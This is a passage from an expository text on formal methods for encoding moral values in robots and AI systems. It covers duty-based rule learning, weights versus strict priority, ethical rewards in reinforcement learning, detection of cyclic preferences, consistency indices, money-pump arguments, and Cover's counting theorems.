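*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other kinds of dilemma. The program builds its list of duties as an ethicist enters cases. If two cases look identical but have opposite answers, the program requires another duty or finer degrees to tell them apart. It starts with a rule that approves every choice, then raises the minimum differences until the rule excludes all the wrong answers. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds another alternative to the rule.

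One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. It has five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. There are six training cases. In one, the driver is speeding to a hospital and the car should leave him alone. In another, he hasn't braked for a person ahead and the car should take control. Weights would have been enough here, because weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the order listed above, agree with all six cases.

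Weights would also have guaranteed an ordering, which the learned rule does not. Anderson and Anderson write that such a rule can define a transitive relation between actions. Under their driving rule, however, doing better on lane-keeping is enough to make an action preferable, and so is doing better on preventing collisions. Take three actions:

- Z is the baseline.
- Y is one degree better than Z at preventing a collision and one degree worse at staying in lane.
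- X is the same as Z except that it is two degrees worse at preventing harm to people.

The rule makes Y preferable to Z and Z preferable to Y, so the two must be tied. X and Y tie in the same way, but Z beats X outright. These ties behave like those created by the one-point risk threshold. A car that treated tied actions as interchangeable could switch from Z to Y and then to X, the worse action.

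GenEth's dilemmas have two options each, so testing the program on them would not reveal this. Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists, and 123 of the 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. About 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (85%). The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx started with.

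### Weights inside a ranking

Designers can also combine weights with strict priority. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) presents the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), which sorts values into layers that work like Grandi and colleagues' priority levels. Within a layer, MARS can add up an action's effects on the values, with or without weights. Each layer's total is a number, so by the earlier proof for priority orderings, MARS always produces an ordering of the options.

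MARS mostly works in the opposite direction from MedEthEx. The user supplies the layers and the system returns the preferred action, but the user can also try different layers to see which give the desired verdicts. Badea reports that MARS could recreate the results of several earlier systems once he had selected a suitable way of adding up the effects. This shows that MARS is flexible, but it is weak evidence for any particular set of layers, since he was free to choose the method.

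The main example is again Hal, the diabetic who could take Carla's insulin. Each action scores +1 or −1 on each value. If Hal's life is alone in the top layer, he takes the insulin. If both lives share the top layer and property is below them, both actions total zero in that layer, because each saves one life and endangers the other. The choice then depends on property, so Hal leaves the insulin.

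Kolker and colleagues' program gave the opposite result for lives of equal rank, mainly because it used the probabilities. The basic version of MARS scores a risk to Carla the same as Hal's near-certain death, but MARS also allows finer scores. If the effects on Carla's life counted half as much, taking the insulin would win in the top layer and property would not affect the choice.

### When weights can imitate a ranking

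Suitable weights can rank plans the same way as strict priority, without any layers. Suppose a robot counts violations, and no plan violates any value more than nine times. If each violation of safety adds 100 to a plan's penalty, each violation of autonomy adds 10 and each violation of privacy adds 1, the robot ranks plans exactly as it would under a strict priority of safety, then autonomy, then privacy. The two lower values can add at most 99 together, so they never outweigh a violation of safety, just as the last two digits of a three-digit number never outweigh a difference in the first.

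No weights can reproduce a strict ranking if the number of violations has no upper limit. If safety is weighted 100 to 1 over privacy, 101 privacy violations outweigh one safety violation, and a larger ratio only raises the number needed. The 200-to-1 weighting in *MoralityGym* approximates a strict ranking well because only a few people can die in the trolley task.

Weights also fail to represent a strict priority when designers can measure the top value ever more finely. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that if two values vary continuously, no scoring function of any kind can represent a strict priority between them. If such a function existed, then at each level of safety, an option with high autonomy would score above an option with low autonomy, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of safety couldn't overlap, because any increase in safety beats any amount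 of autonomy. Each gap would contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. This is impossible because fractions can be listed one after another, while the points on a continuous scale can't.

A robot stores numbers with limited precision, so Debreu's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but the weights may have to be enormous. If the robot measures risk to a ten-thousandth of a percentage point and an option can override up to ten decisions, S has to be more than 100,000 times A. With weights like that, the robot would again switch off the television for a negligible gain in safety.

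### Weights in a robot's training

The choice between weights and priority matters in practice for robots that learn by trial and error. Such a robot usually trains on a single number, its reward, and gradually finds a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. If its designers want it to put ethics strictly before its task, they have to express that priority as a weight to train it on one number.

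Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a finite weight can be enough. Their robot receives its task reward plus an "ethical weight" times an ethical reward, which consists of penalties for breaking norms and bonuses for praiseworthy acts. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies:

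| Policy | Task reward | Norms broken |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 0 |
| Reckless | 10 | 1 |

Under strict priority, the careful policy ranks first, idle second and reckless last. The reckless policy gains 4 over the careful one by breaking one norm, so any ethical weight above 4 puts the careful policy first. The general proof uses the same idea. A finite environment allows only finitely many policies that don't involve chance. For each unethical one, some finite weight is enough to keep it from ranking first, and the largest of these weights works for all of them.

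The weight needed depends on which states the robot might be in. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the method to a simulated rescue dilemma. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always began in the same state, but guaranteeing ethical behaviour from every state required 3.56. A designer who tested only the usual starting state could therefore set the weight far too low.

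The exact method also works only in small environments. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) reports that an earlier study had to shrink a resource-gathering game to a 3-by-4 grid with two agents. Mayoral-Macau first trains a reference policy that puts ethics strictly first, then searches for roughly the smallest weight that makes agents behave just as ethically. Early results with five agents and a larger map were promising, but the exact method's guarantee does not automatically apply to an approximate search.

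The guarantee has a more basic limit for robots with several moral values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that at least one policy does as well as possible on both parts of the ethical reward, norms and praiseworthy acts. If the care robot can do the most good only by breaking a confidence, no policy is "ethical" in their sense and the theorem does not apply. Their weight settles conflicts between ethics and the robot's task, but not conflicts between moral values such as safety and privacy.

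Skalse and Abate (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those objectives. A single reward therefore cannot represent strict priority among objectives, except in special cases such as when two objectives always rank policies the same way.

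The two results are compatible because they concern different requirements. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require only that the right policy rank first, while Skalse and Abate require all policies to be ranked correctly, including the bad ones, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

With an ethical weight of 5, the delivery robot's careful policy scores 6, reckless 5 and idle 0. The careful policy correctly ranks first, but a robot that has not yet discovered it will learn to be reckless, whereas strict priority would have it stay idle. A weight above 10 corrects this. The ranking can still be wrong when policies involve chance. A policy that is careful 999 times in 1,000 and reckless once sometimes breaks a norm, so strict priority ranks it below idle. Even with a weight of 1,000, it scores about 5, above idle. A weight above 6,004 would put it below idle,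 but a policy with a small enough chance of recklessness would still score above idle.

Whether this counts against weights depends on what the robot might do when it is reckless. If it might bump into a chair, few people would prefer that it stand idle forever, and the weighted ranking seems better than the strict one. The result for a weight of 5 is more worrying, because a policy that breaks the norm every time earns the higher reward.

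Strict priority is one of several rules that a single reward can't express. Skalse and Abate show that, again apart from special cases, it also can't express maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum level, meeting as many minimum levels as possible, or doing as well as possible on the worst-served objective. For example, under the last rule, a robot that can protect either safety or privacy at each step may need to choose the one it has protected less so far, but a standard reward depends only on the current situation and action. Designers who want such rules need learning algorithms that keep the objectives separate, and these already exist for strict priority and for minimum levels.

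## When pairwise verdicts form a single ordering

Designers may have only a list of verdicts on pairs of options, such as "keep quiet rather than press her", without a ranking of values or a set of weights. They can still check whether some ordering of the options agrees with every verdict. A list can fit an ordering even when it fits no weights, because an ordering doesn't specify how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. For example, if the three verdicts that no weights fit concern six different options, many orderings agree with all three.

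A verdict is strict if it ranks one item above another, which rules out ties. When all the verdicts on a finite set of items are strict, some ordering agrees with every verdict exactly when the verdicts contain no cycle. The items can be values, options or sets of values.

A cycle of any length rules out an ordering, as it did for the verdicts from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. By transitivity, the first item would have to rank above the last, but the final verdict ranks the last above the first.

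To prove the converse, we can build the ordering with a procedure that Arthur Kahn described in 1962:

1. Find an item that loses to no other remaining item.
2. Remove it and add it to the end of a list.
3. Repeat until no items remain.

Step 1 can fail only if there is a cycle. It fails when every remaining item loses to another remaining item. If we start at any of these items and keep moving to one that beats it, we eventually return to an item we have already visited, because there are finitely many. The steps in between form a cycle. If there is no cycle, the procedure finishes, and its list agrees with every verdict. When X beats Y, the procedure can't remove Y until it has removed X, so X comes first.

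### Sorting five values

Suppose the designers of the care robot want to rank five values and have given five verdicts:

- safety over autonomy
- safety over truthfulness
- autonomy over privacy
- privacy over tidiness
- truthfulness over tidiness

The procedure then runs as follows:

| Round | Values that lose to nothing remaining | Value removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | safety | safety |
| 2 | autonomy, truthfulness | autonomy |
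| 3 | privacy, truthfulness | privacy |
| 4 | truthfulness | truthfulness |
| 5 | tidiness | tidiness |

In rounds 2 and 3 the procedure could have removed truthfulness instead, so truthfulness can come second, third or fourth, and three of the 120 possible orderings fit the five verdicts. Suppose the woman's daughter asks whether her mother took the tablet, and only a lie would keep the secret. Under strict priority, a robot with the ordering in the table lies, because privacy comes before truthfulness, while a robot with either of the other two orderings tells the truth. Designers who use the first ordering the program prints will therefore choose between these behaviors unintentionally.

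The designers' verdicts fit only one ordering when they cover every pair of neighbours in it. The designers don't need to judge every pair, and may have left some out because neither value seems more important. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) gives the simplest case, with verdicts of "A over B" and "B over C" but none on A and C. This list is not transitive, because "A over C" is missing, but scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C agree with it. Designers checking an unfinished list should therefore look for cycles rather than missing verdicts.

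Suppose the designers now add "tidiness over autonomy", because residents share the kitchen and have to clear their dishes. The procedure removes safety and truthfulness and then stops, because autonomy loses to tidiness, tidiness loses to privacy, and privacy loses to autonomy. Whenever the procedure stops early, the remaining items contain a cycle, so the designers can look for it there. The procedure takes little computing time even for long lists.

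Ties require a stricter condition. As Gorno and Monteiro recount, Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976 that an ordering can preserve all the strict verdicts and all the ties exactly when no cycle of verdicts and ties includes a strict verdict. GenEth's driving rule fails this condition. X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but Z beats X, so no ordering can keep both ties and the strict verdict. If the designers treat the ties as missing verdicts, they can use the ordering Z, Y, X. Software that records "equally good" and "nobody has decided" in the same way can therefore hide or create an inconsistency.

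### Saying how many times more a value matters

Verdicts can also be numerical. In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, a decision method, people state how many times more one item matters than another, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (absolutely more). For values, these numbers make sense only once the units are fixed, and here the units are the same as for the robot's weights.

Write a(ij) for the number of times more that value i matters than value j, so that a(ji) is 1 divided by a(ij). Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, state the condition under which one set of weights gives all these ratios. For every three values i, j and k,

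a(ij) × a(jk) = a(ik)

If safety matters twice as much as autonomy and autonomy twice as much as privacy, safety must matter four times as much as privacy. In general, a(ij) × a(jk) must equal a(ik). This condition is necessary for a single set of weights to produce all the ratios, because a(ij) is the weight of i divided by the weight of j, so the weight of j cancels in the product. It is also sufficient, because we can construct the weights by giving one value, say privacy, a weight of 1 and every other value a weight equal to its ratio to privacy. The condition then guarantees that these weights also produce the remaining ratios.

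Few sets of answers meet it exactly. With four values and Saaty's scale of whole numbers and their reciprocals, Obata and Shiraishi report that only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible sets of ratios do. Saaty therefore proposed measuring how far the ratios are from fitting:

1. For each value, multiply its ratio to every value (including 1 for itself) by that other value's weight, and add up the results. Find weights for which every total is the same multiple of the value's own weight. With n values, this multiple is n if the ratios fit perfectly and larger if they don't.
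2. Subtract n from the multiple and divide by n − 1. The result is the consistency index.
3. Divide the index by the average index for random ratios, which is 0.58 for three values. The result is the consistency ratio.

Suppose the designers give ratios of 2, 2 and 3, where consistency requires the last to be 4. Weights of about 3.3, 1.8 and 1 give a multiple of 3.009, so the index is 0.0046 and the consistency ratio is about 0.008, far below the usual limit of 0.1. Now suppose they give a cycle instead, with safety twice as important as autonomy, autonomy twice as important as privacy, and privacy twice as important as safety. The weights come out equal and each value's total is 1 + 2 + ½ = 3.5, so the index is 0.25 and the consistency ratio is about 0.43. Designers who thought the three values mattered equally would get the same weights, so designers who look only at the weights will miss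 the cycle.

Two more cases show that the consistency ratio is not a test for cycles:

| Safety to autonomy | Autonomy to privacy | Safety to privacy | Cycle? | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | no | 0.008 |
| 2 | 2 | ½ | yes | 0.43 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | no | 0.48 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |

The third row has a clear ordering, but it scores worse than the cycle above it because its ratios require safety to matter 81 times as much as privacy, and the scale stops at 9. The last row is a mild cycle, yet its score is well within the limit. Designers who want an ordering should therefore run the sorting procedure as well.

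The limit has a weak foundation. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (2013) describes drawing each random ratio with equal probability from the scale between 1/9 and 9. A consistency ratio of 0.1 therefore means that the answers are a tenth as inconsistent as random ones, which is a modest standard for a robot that looks after people. Saaty first applied the 0.1 limit to the index and later to the ratio. Obata and Shiraishi write that the original limit had no theoretical basis and that it is unclear whether it is equally strict for short and long lists. Saaty later tightened it to 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four, but the mild cycle still passes.

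Other measures exist, but they can disagree sharply. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) reports sets of ratios that one measure rates as extremely inconsistent and another as almost consistent. Leaving out difficult comparisons can also make the ratios look more consistent than they are. According to *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026), a common method fills in missing ratios with the numbers that minimize the index, so the usual averages for random ratios no longer apply and researchers have had to recalculate them.

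### Money pumps

So far the reason for avoiding cycles has been that they are inconsistent, and designers may wonder what harm inconsistency does. The best-known answer is the money pump. Muñoz's *Sources of Transitivity* cites an early example by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes from 1955.

Return to the cycle over the heart tablet, in which telling the family beats keeping quiet, keeping quiet beats pressing her, and pressing her beats telling the family. The robot plans to tell the family, and a dishonest company offers it three changes of plan:

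1. It can switch to pressing her for free. It prefers pressing her, so it accepts.
2. It can then switch to keeping quiet for free. It prefers keeping quiet, so it accepts.
3. It can then switch back to telling the family for one euro of the woman's money. If its preference is worth more than a euro, it accepts.

The robot now has its original plan and the woman has lost a euro. The company can start again.

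This version works only on a robot that doesn't anticipate its own later choices. *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends arguments of this kind, explains how a robot with foresight avoids it. A robot that knows about all three offers can predict that it would accept the third. Accepting the second would therefore lead to telling the family and losing a euro, which the robot likes less than pressing her. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

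The company can get round this by asking for the money first, in what the book calls the Upfront Money Pump. The robot again plans to tell the family:

1. It can pay a euro to settle on telling the family.
2. If it refuses, it can switch to keeping quiet for free.
3. If it refuses that too, it can switch to pressing her for free.

The robot would accept the third offer, because it prefers pressing her to telling the family. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to pressing her, and the robot prefers keeping quiet, so it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would then lead to keeping quiet, and the robot prefers telling the family, even if that costs a euro. So it accepts the first offer and pays a euro to tell the family, which it could have done for free by refusing all three offers. In effect, it is paying to stop itself from acting on its later verdicts. The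 same trick works on longer cycles if the company adds more offers.

The book says explicitly that the argument is meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that anyone is likely to exploit them. Designers, however, care a great deal about how likely exploitation is. They could also guard against it by programming the robot never to reopen a decision. The book rejects this defence for rational agents, and its argument assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about, but designers don't have to accept that assumption for a machine. The money pump is therefore a warning to them about robots that keep reconsidering, but it isn't a conclusive reason to remove every cycle.

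Predictability is a more practical reason. If the robot's verdicts on options form an ordering, anyone who knows it can predict what the robot will choose from any set of options. With a cycle, the choice can depend on the order in which the robot compares them:

| First comparison | Winner | Winner then faces | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell the family or keep quiet | tell the family | press her | press her |
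| keep quiet or press her | keep quiet | tell the family | tell the family |
| press her or tell the family | press her | keep quiet | keep quiet |

Designers can make the robot predictable by fixing the order in which it compares options, but its choices would still be hard to explain. If the woman asks why the robot pressed her instead of keeping quiet, it can't say that pressing her was better, because it has already judged that keeping quiet is better. If its verdicts formed a single ordering, the robot could always explain why it didn't choose another option, even if only by saying that the other option ranks lower.

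### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

According to these arguments, a cycle is a fault in the robot or its designers. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that the cycle may be in the values themselves. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, presents one of Rachels's examples as a sequence of 26 painful experiences. The first is one year of excruciating pain, and each later one is slightly milder but lasts twice as long as the one before. The last is more than 33 million years of mild pain, such as that of a hangnail.

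To many people, each experience seems better than the next, because it lasts half as long and is only slightly more intense. But the hangnail also seems better than the year of agony. If all these judgements are correct, "better than" forms a cycle.

Temkin's explanation is that different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration is decisive between neighbours, whose pain is almost equally intense, but intensity is decisive between the two ends. Temkin calls this the Essentially Comparative View. Muñoz contrasts it with the Internal Aspects View, on which an option has a fixed value whatever we compare it with. If that value is a single number, cycles are impossible for the same reason that weights can't produce them. Muñoz adds that even fixed values could produce cycles if each value has several dimensions and we combine the dimensions by some rule other than addition.

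The robot's one-point risk threshold produced a cycle with a similar shape. The robot chose based on autonomy when the options had nearly equal risks, and based on safety when the options were switching off the television and accepting the refusal. On Temkin's view, such a cycle could accurately describe what matters rather than being a defect in the rule. But according to a review of his book *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds only that we *might* have to give up transitivity, and he calls the way forward "murky, at best".

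John Broome replied that transitivity is a matter of logic. "Better than" is a comparative, like "taller than", and if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, Ann has to be taller than Cal. On his view, someone who denies this for "better than" has misunderstood the word. According to Nebel, Temkin answers that "better than" may be transitive by definition in one sense, but that another sense refers to an important moral relation that need not be transitive. This answer seems fair, though limited, because a point about the word "better" can't settle how the options compare morally.

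Broome also distrusts anyone's intuitions about very large numbers. That is some reason to doubt our intuitions about 33 million years of hangnail pain, and a stronger reason to doubt them about Rachels's original sequence, which ends at 10 to the power of 50 years as quoted in Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*. But the objection doesn't apply to short cycles like the robot's, which involve no large numbers.

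Nebel's own objection is harder to avoid. He adds the same amount of ecstasy to every experience in the sequence, choosing the amount so that the first experience is neutral overall, and then argues as follows:

1. Each experience is worse than the one before, and one of the early ones, say the fourth, is bad overall.
2. Anything worse than something bad is also bad. So the fifth is bad, then the sixth, and so on to the last.
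3. The first experience is supposed to be worse than the last, so the first is bad too.

But the first experience was neutral. The argument doesn't rely on transitivity, so a defender of the cycle can't dismiss it as circular. The defender has to say that something neutral can be worse than something bad, or that nothing is good or bad. Nebel instead rejects the cycle and tentatively compares the sequence to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

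### What a designer needs

Nebel's objection is strong evidence against cycles in "better than", but it doesn't rule out cycles in a robot's verdicts. Designers can tell a robot to "keep quiet rather than press her" when those are the two options, without claiming that either is good or bad.

Verdicts that seem to form a cycle may concern different options, which is worth checking first. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle, but staying at home to avoid a mountain may be cowardly, while staying at home to avoid Rome is not. If so, these are two different options and the cycle disappears. Similarly, when the designers preferred pressing her on Wednesday, the care service required the robot to act. Telling nobody, or telling the wrong person, would ignore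 that requirement, which may make it a different act from Monday's. Such redescription needs a limit, because if every difference counted, no verdicts could conflict. The book treats two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference between them.

If the cycle is real, the robot may still have a clear choice, because it only needs to pick one option, not rank them all. If a second reminder would work and the designers prefer it to each of the other three options, the robot should give the reminder, despite the cycle among the others. Even for Rachels's sequence, *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several ways to settle which option is best overall, and that none of them depends on whether "better than" is transitive.

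A cycle at the top is more awkward, because every option the robot could take loses to another. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers the Uncovered-Choice Rule for this case, which excludes an option if some available alternative beats both it and everything it beats. Suppose telling the neighbour beats nothing and loses to keeping quiet. The rule then excludes telling the neighbour. It leaves telling the family, keeping quiet and pressing her, because each of these loses to only one of the other two and beats the third, which the option it loses to does not beat.

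The robot can then pick any of the three, but it has to stick to its choice. The book shows that an agent that applies this rule afresh at every step can still lose money to the original money pump, because once its first plan is no longer available for free, the rule allows it to buy the plan back.

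## How added values and dilemmas destroy consistency

If a robot has n values, n − 1 strict verdicts that link all the values without forming a loop always fit some ordering. Designers can build that ordering one value at a time, so that a single verdict connects each new value to those already ranked. The new value goes at the top if the verdict favors it and at the bottom if not.

Every further verdict closes a loop that can turn out to be a cycle, and the risk is greater for shorter loops. The care robot's designers started with five verdicts on five values, and the fifth closed a loop through all of them. A loop of five strict verdicts has 32 possible outcomes, and only two are cycles, because all five verdicts have to point the same way round. When the designers added "tidiness over autonomy", they closed a loop of only three verdicts. Two of its eight possible outcomes are cycles, and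 the designers' verdicts formed one of them.

If a list of comparisons has no loops, any answers the designers give will be consistent, so consistency is no evidence about their judgement. For example, designers who compare the other values only with safety will never find a cycle.

### Verdicts on every pair

Now suppose the designers judge every pair of values. With n values there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the strict verdicts can form 2^(n(n−1)/2) different patterns. Each of the n! orderings produces exactly one of these patterns, and no two orderings produce the same one. If a coin toss decides each verdict, the probability that the verdicts fit an ordering is therefore n! divided by 2^(n(n−1)/2):

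| Values | Verdicts | Orderings | Patterns | Chance of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1,024 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 2,097,152 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,800 | about 35 trillion | about 1 in 10 million |

Each added value divides the chance of consistency by a larger number than the one before. An eighth value can go in any of eight places in a ranking of seven, but it requires seven new verdicts, which can turn out in 128 ways. Adding it therefore divides the chance by 16.

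When the designers have judged every pair, they only need to look for cycles of three. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, point out that every longer cycle contains one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. If C beats A, then A, B and C form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

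The statisticians Kendall and Smith used this fact to measure how far a list is from an ordering. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles of three to the largest number possible. It is 1 when the verdicts fit an ordering and 0 when they contain as many cycles as possible. Seven values form 35 groups of three, and at most 14 of these can be cycles. If the verdicts are random, each group has a 25% chance of being a cycle, so there are 8.75 cycles on average, which gives a coefficient of about 0.38.

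### Verdicts that are nearly always right

Designers presumably choose more accurately than a coin flip. Suppose they have a true ordering in mind but get each comparison wrong with an independent probability of 5%. With seven values, the probability that all 21 comparisons are right is 0.95 to the power of 21, or 34%. With ten values and 45 comparisons, it is 10%.

Some errors leave the verdicts consistent. Suppose the true ordering is safety, autonomy, privacy, tidiness. If the only error is "privacy over autonomy", the verdicts still fit an ordering, with those two values swapped. If the only error is "tidiness over safety", the verdicts contain two cycles of three values, because safety beats autonomy and privacy, which both beat tidiness. In general, a single error creates one cycle of three for each value that lies between the two misjudged ones in the true ordering, so an error about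 neighbouring values creates none.

Several errors together can also produce a different ordering. With seven values, an ordering that differs from the true one on k pairs has a probability of 0.05^k × 0.95^(21−k). Summing this over all 5,040 orderings gives a 47% chance of consistency, compared with a 34% chance that every verdict is right. With ten values, the chance of consistency is 16%. More than a quarter of the seven-value lists that pass the test for cycles contain at least one error, so passing is weak evidence that the designers have recovered their true ordering.

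Perfect consistency is also a harsh standard for long lists of values. In this model, each group of three values has a 4.75% chance (0.05 × 0.95) of forming a cycle, so there are about 1.7 cycles on average with seven values and 5.7 with ten. The average coefficient of consistency barely changes, from 0.88 to 0.86, but the chance of having no cycles falls from 47% to 16% because equally careful designers have more comparisons in which to make a mistake.

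A fixed error rate for every pair of values is unrealistic. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) makes this objection with an example from sport, where the stronger team's chance of winning usually depends on how much stronger it is. Similarly, designers are more likely to misjudge privacy against truthfulness than safety against tidiness. Consistency depends on where these errors fall as well as how many there are. If designers misjudge only neighbours in the true ordering, with a probability of 17.5% for each pair, they still make about one error per list of seven values on average, but their verdicts fit an ordering 87% of the time.

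### How many dilemmas weights can absorb

Adding dilemmas can also produce a list of verdicts that no set of weights satisfies. Each verdict is a linear inequality, as explained earlier, and with three values the weights S, A and P are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Each dilemma corresponds to a plane through the origin, and the weights on each side of the plane favour a different option. Together, the planes divide the space into regions. All the weights within a region give the same verdicts, so the number of regions equals the number of patterns of verdicts that weights can produce.

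Three planes normally cut the space into eight regions, one for each pattern of three verdicts. But a fourth plane can't cut all eight. The other three planes cross it in three lines through the origin, which divide it into six wedges. Each wedge cuts one region in two, so the fourth plane adds six regions, for a total of 14. The fifth plane adds eight and the sixth adds ten. After N dilemmas there are N² − N + 2 regions, whereas the number of patterns doubles with every dilemma:

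| Dilemmas | Patterns that weights fit | All patterns | Chance that weights fit random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 50% |
| 10 | 92 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 20 | 382 | 1,048,576 | 0.04% |

The general result is the function-counting theorem that Thomas Cover, an engineer at Stanford, published in 1965. For N dilemmas and d values, the number of patterns that weights can fit is

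C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where "N−1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of N − 1. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it from the rule C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), which generalises the argument about wedges. The new regions are as numerous as the pieces into which the old planes divide the new one, and the new plane has one dimension fewer.

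The chance is exactly 50% whenever there are twice as many dilemmas as values. Dividing C(N, d) by the 2^N possible patterns gives the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is 2d, the number of tosses is 2d − 1, which is odd, so "fewer than d heads" means more tails than heads. Cover (1964) shows in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* that if random dilemmas arrive one at a time, the number that weights can fit before the first failure has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed for d heads. That number is 2d on average, or about two random verdicts per weight.

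The drop around this threshold is gradual for three values and becomes steeper as values are added. With ten values, the chance that random verdicts fit is 91% for 15 dilemmas, 50% for 20 and 3% for 30. As the number of values grows toward infinity, the drop becomes a step, according to *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), with almost all random verdicts fitting below the threshold and almost none above it.

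Adding values makes it easier to find weights that fit the verdicts, although it also makes cycles more likely when there is a verdict on every pair of values. For ten random dilemmas, the chance that weights fit is 9% with three values, 25% with four and 50% with five. Once there are as many values as dilemmas, weights can normally fit any verdicts, including random ones. If designers keep adding values until the weights fit, the fit doesn't show whether their verdicts make sense.

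### Two assumptions behind the count

Cover's theorem allows negative weights, which is why negative weights could satisfy the three verdicts that no positive weights fit. Requiring a weight to be positive adds an inequality, much as another verdict does. If a gain on any value is as likely as a loss in each dilemma, whatever happens to the other values, requiring all three weights to be positive lowers the chance that some weights fit every verdict as much as three extra dilemmas would. The chance falls to 50% for three dilemmas, 14% for six and 2% for ten. Part of this drop comes from dilemmas in which one option dominates the other, because a coin flip picks the dominated option half the time. Designers would never knowingly pick it, so their chances should be better.

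The theorem also assumes that the dilemmas are in "general position". With three values, this means that no plane through the origin contains the difference arrows of three dilemmas. The three evenings with the heart tablet violate this assumption because their differences add up to zero and so lie in one plane. Weights can produce only six of the eight patterns of verdicts, one for each ordering of the three options, so random verdicts have a 75% chance of being consistent, not 100%.

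*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that the count is always lower when the dilemmas are not in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) adds that the exact number is then harder to find. Real lists are often not in general position. For example, three dilemmas that involve only safety and privacy never are, because their differences on autonomy are all zero. The table's percentages are therefore upper limits for weights of either sign.

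### Orderings that no weights produce

Even verdicts that form a perfect ordering may not fit any weights. Cover returned to the problem in 1967 with the example of an art judge who gives each painting several numerical scores and ranks the paintings by a weighted average. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counts the rankings that such a judge can produce. If Q(n, d) is the number for n paintings with d scores each, then

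Q(n+1, d) = Q(n, d) + n × Q(n, d−1)

With three scores, the judge can produce all 24 orderings of four paintings, 72 of the 120 orderings of five and 172 of the 720 orderings of six. For ten paintings, the judge can produce only 1,742 of the 3,628,800 orderings, or about 1 in 2,000. The judge can be sure of producing every ordering only if the number of scores is at least one less than the number of paintings. Like the earlier theorem, these counts assume general position and allow negative weights.

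Designers might want some of the missing orderings. Suppose four options score (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 6) and (2, 2) on autonomy and privacy. The last option's score on each value is the average of the other three options' scores, so its weighted total is the average of their totals, and no weights can rank it first. Designers who prefer a moderate compromise to doing very well on one value and badly on the other would have to change the scale or stop using weights.

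Changing the scale doesn't help when each value is either satisfied or violated and the designers rank sets of satisfied values. Mathematicians have studied such rankings mostly as rankings of events by likelihood, and have asked when numerical probabilities can reproduce them. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, define these rankings by conditions equivalent to the two mild assumptions used earlier to compare sets of the care robot's values. The second assumption, that members shared by two sets don't affect which ranks higher, comes from the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti.

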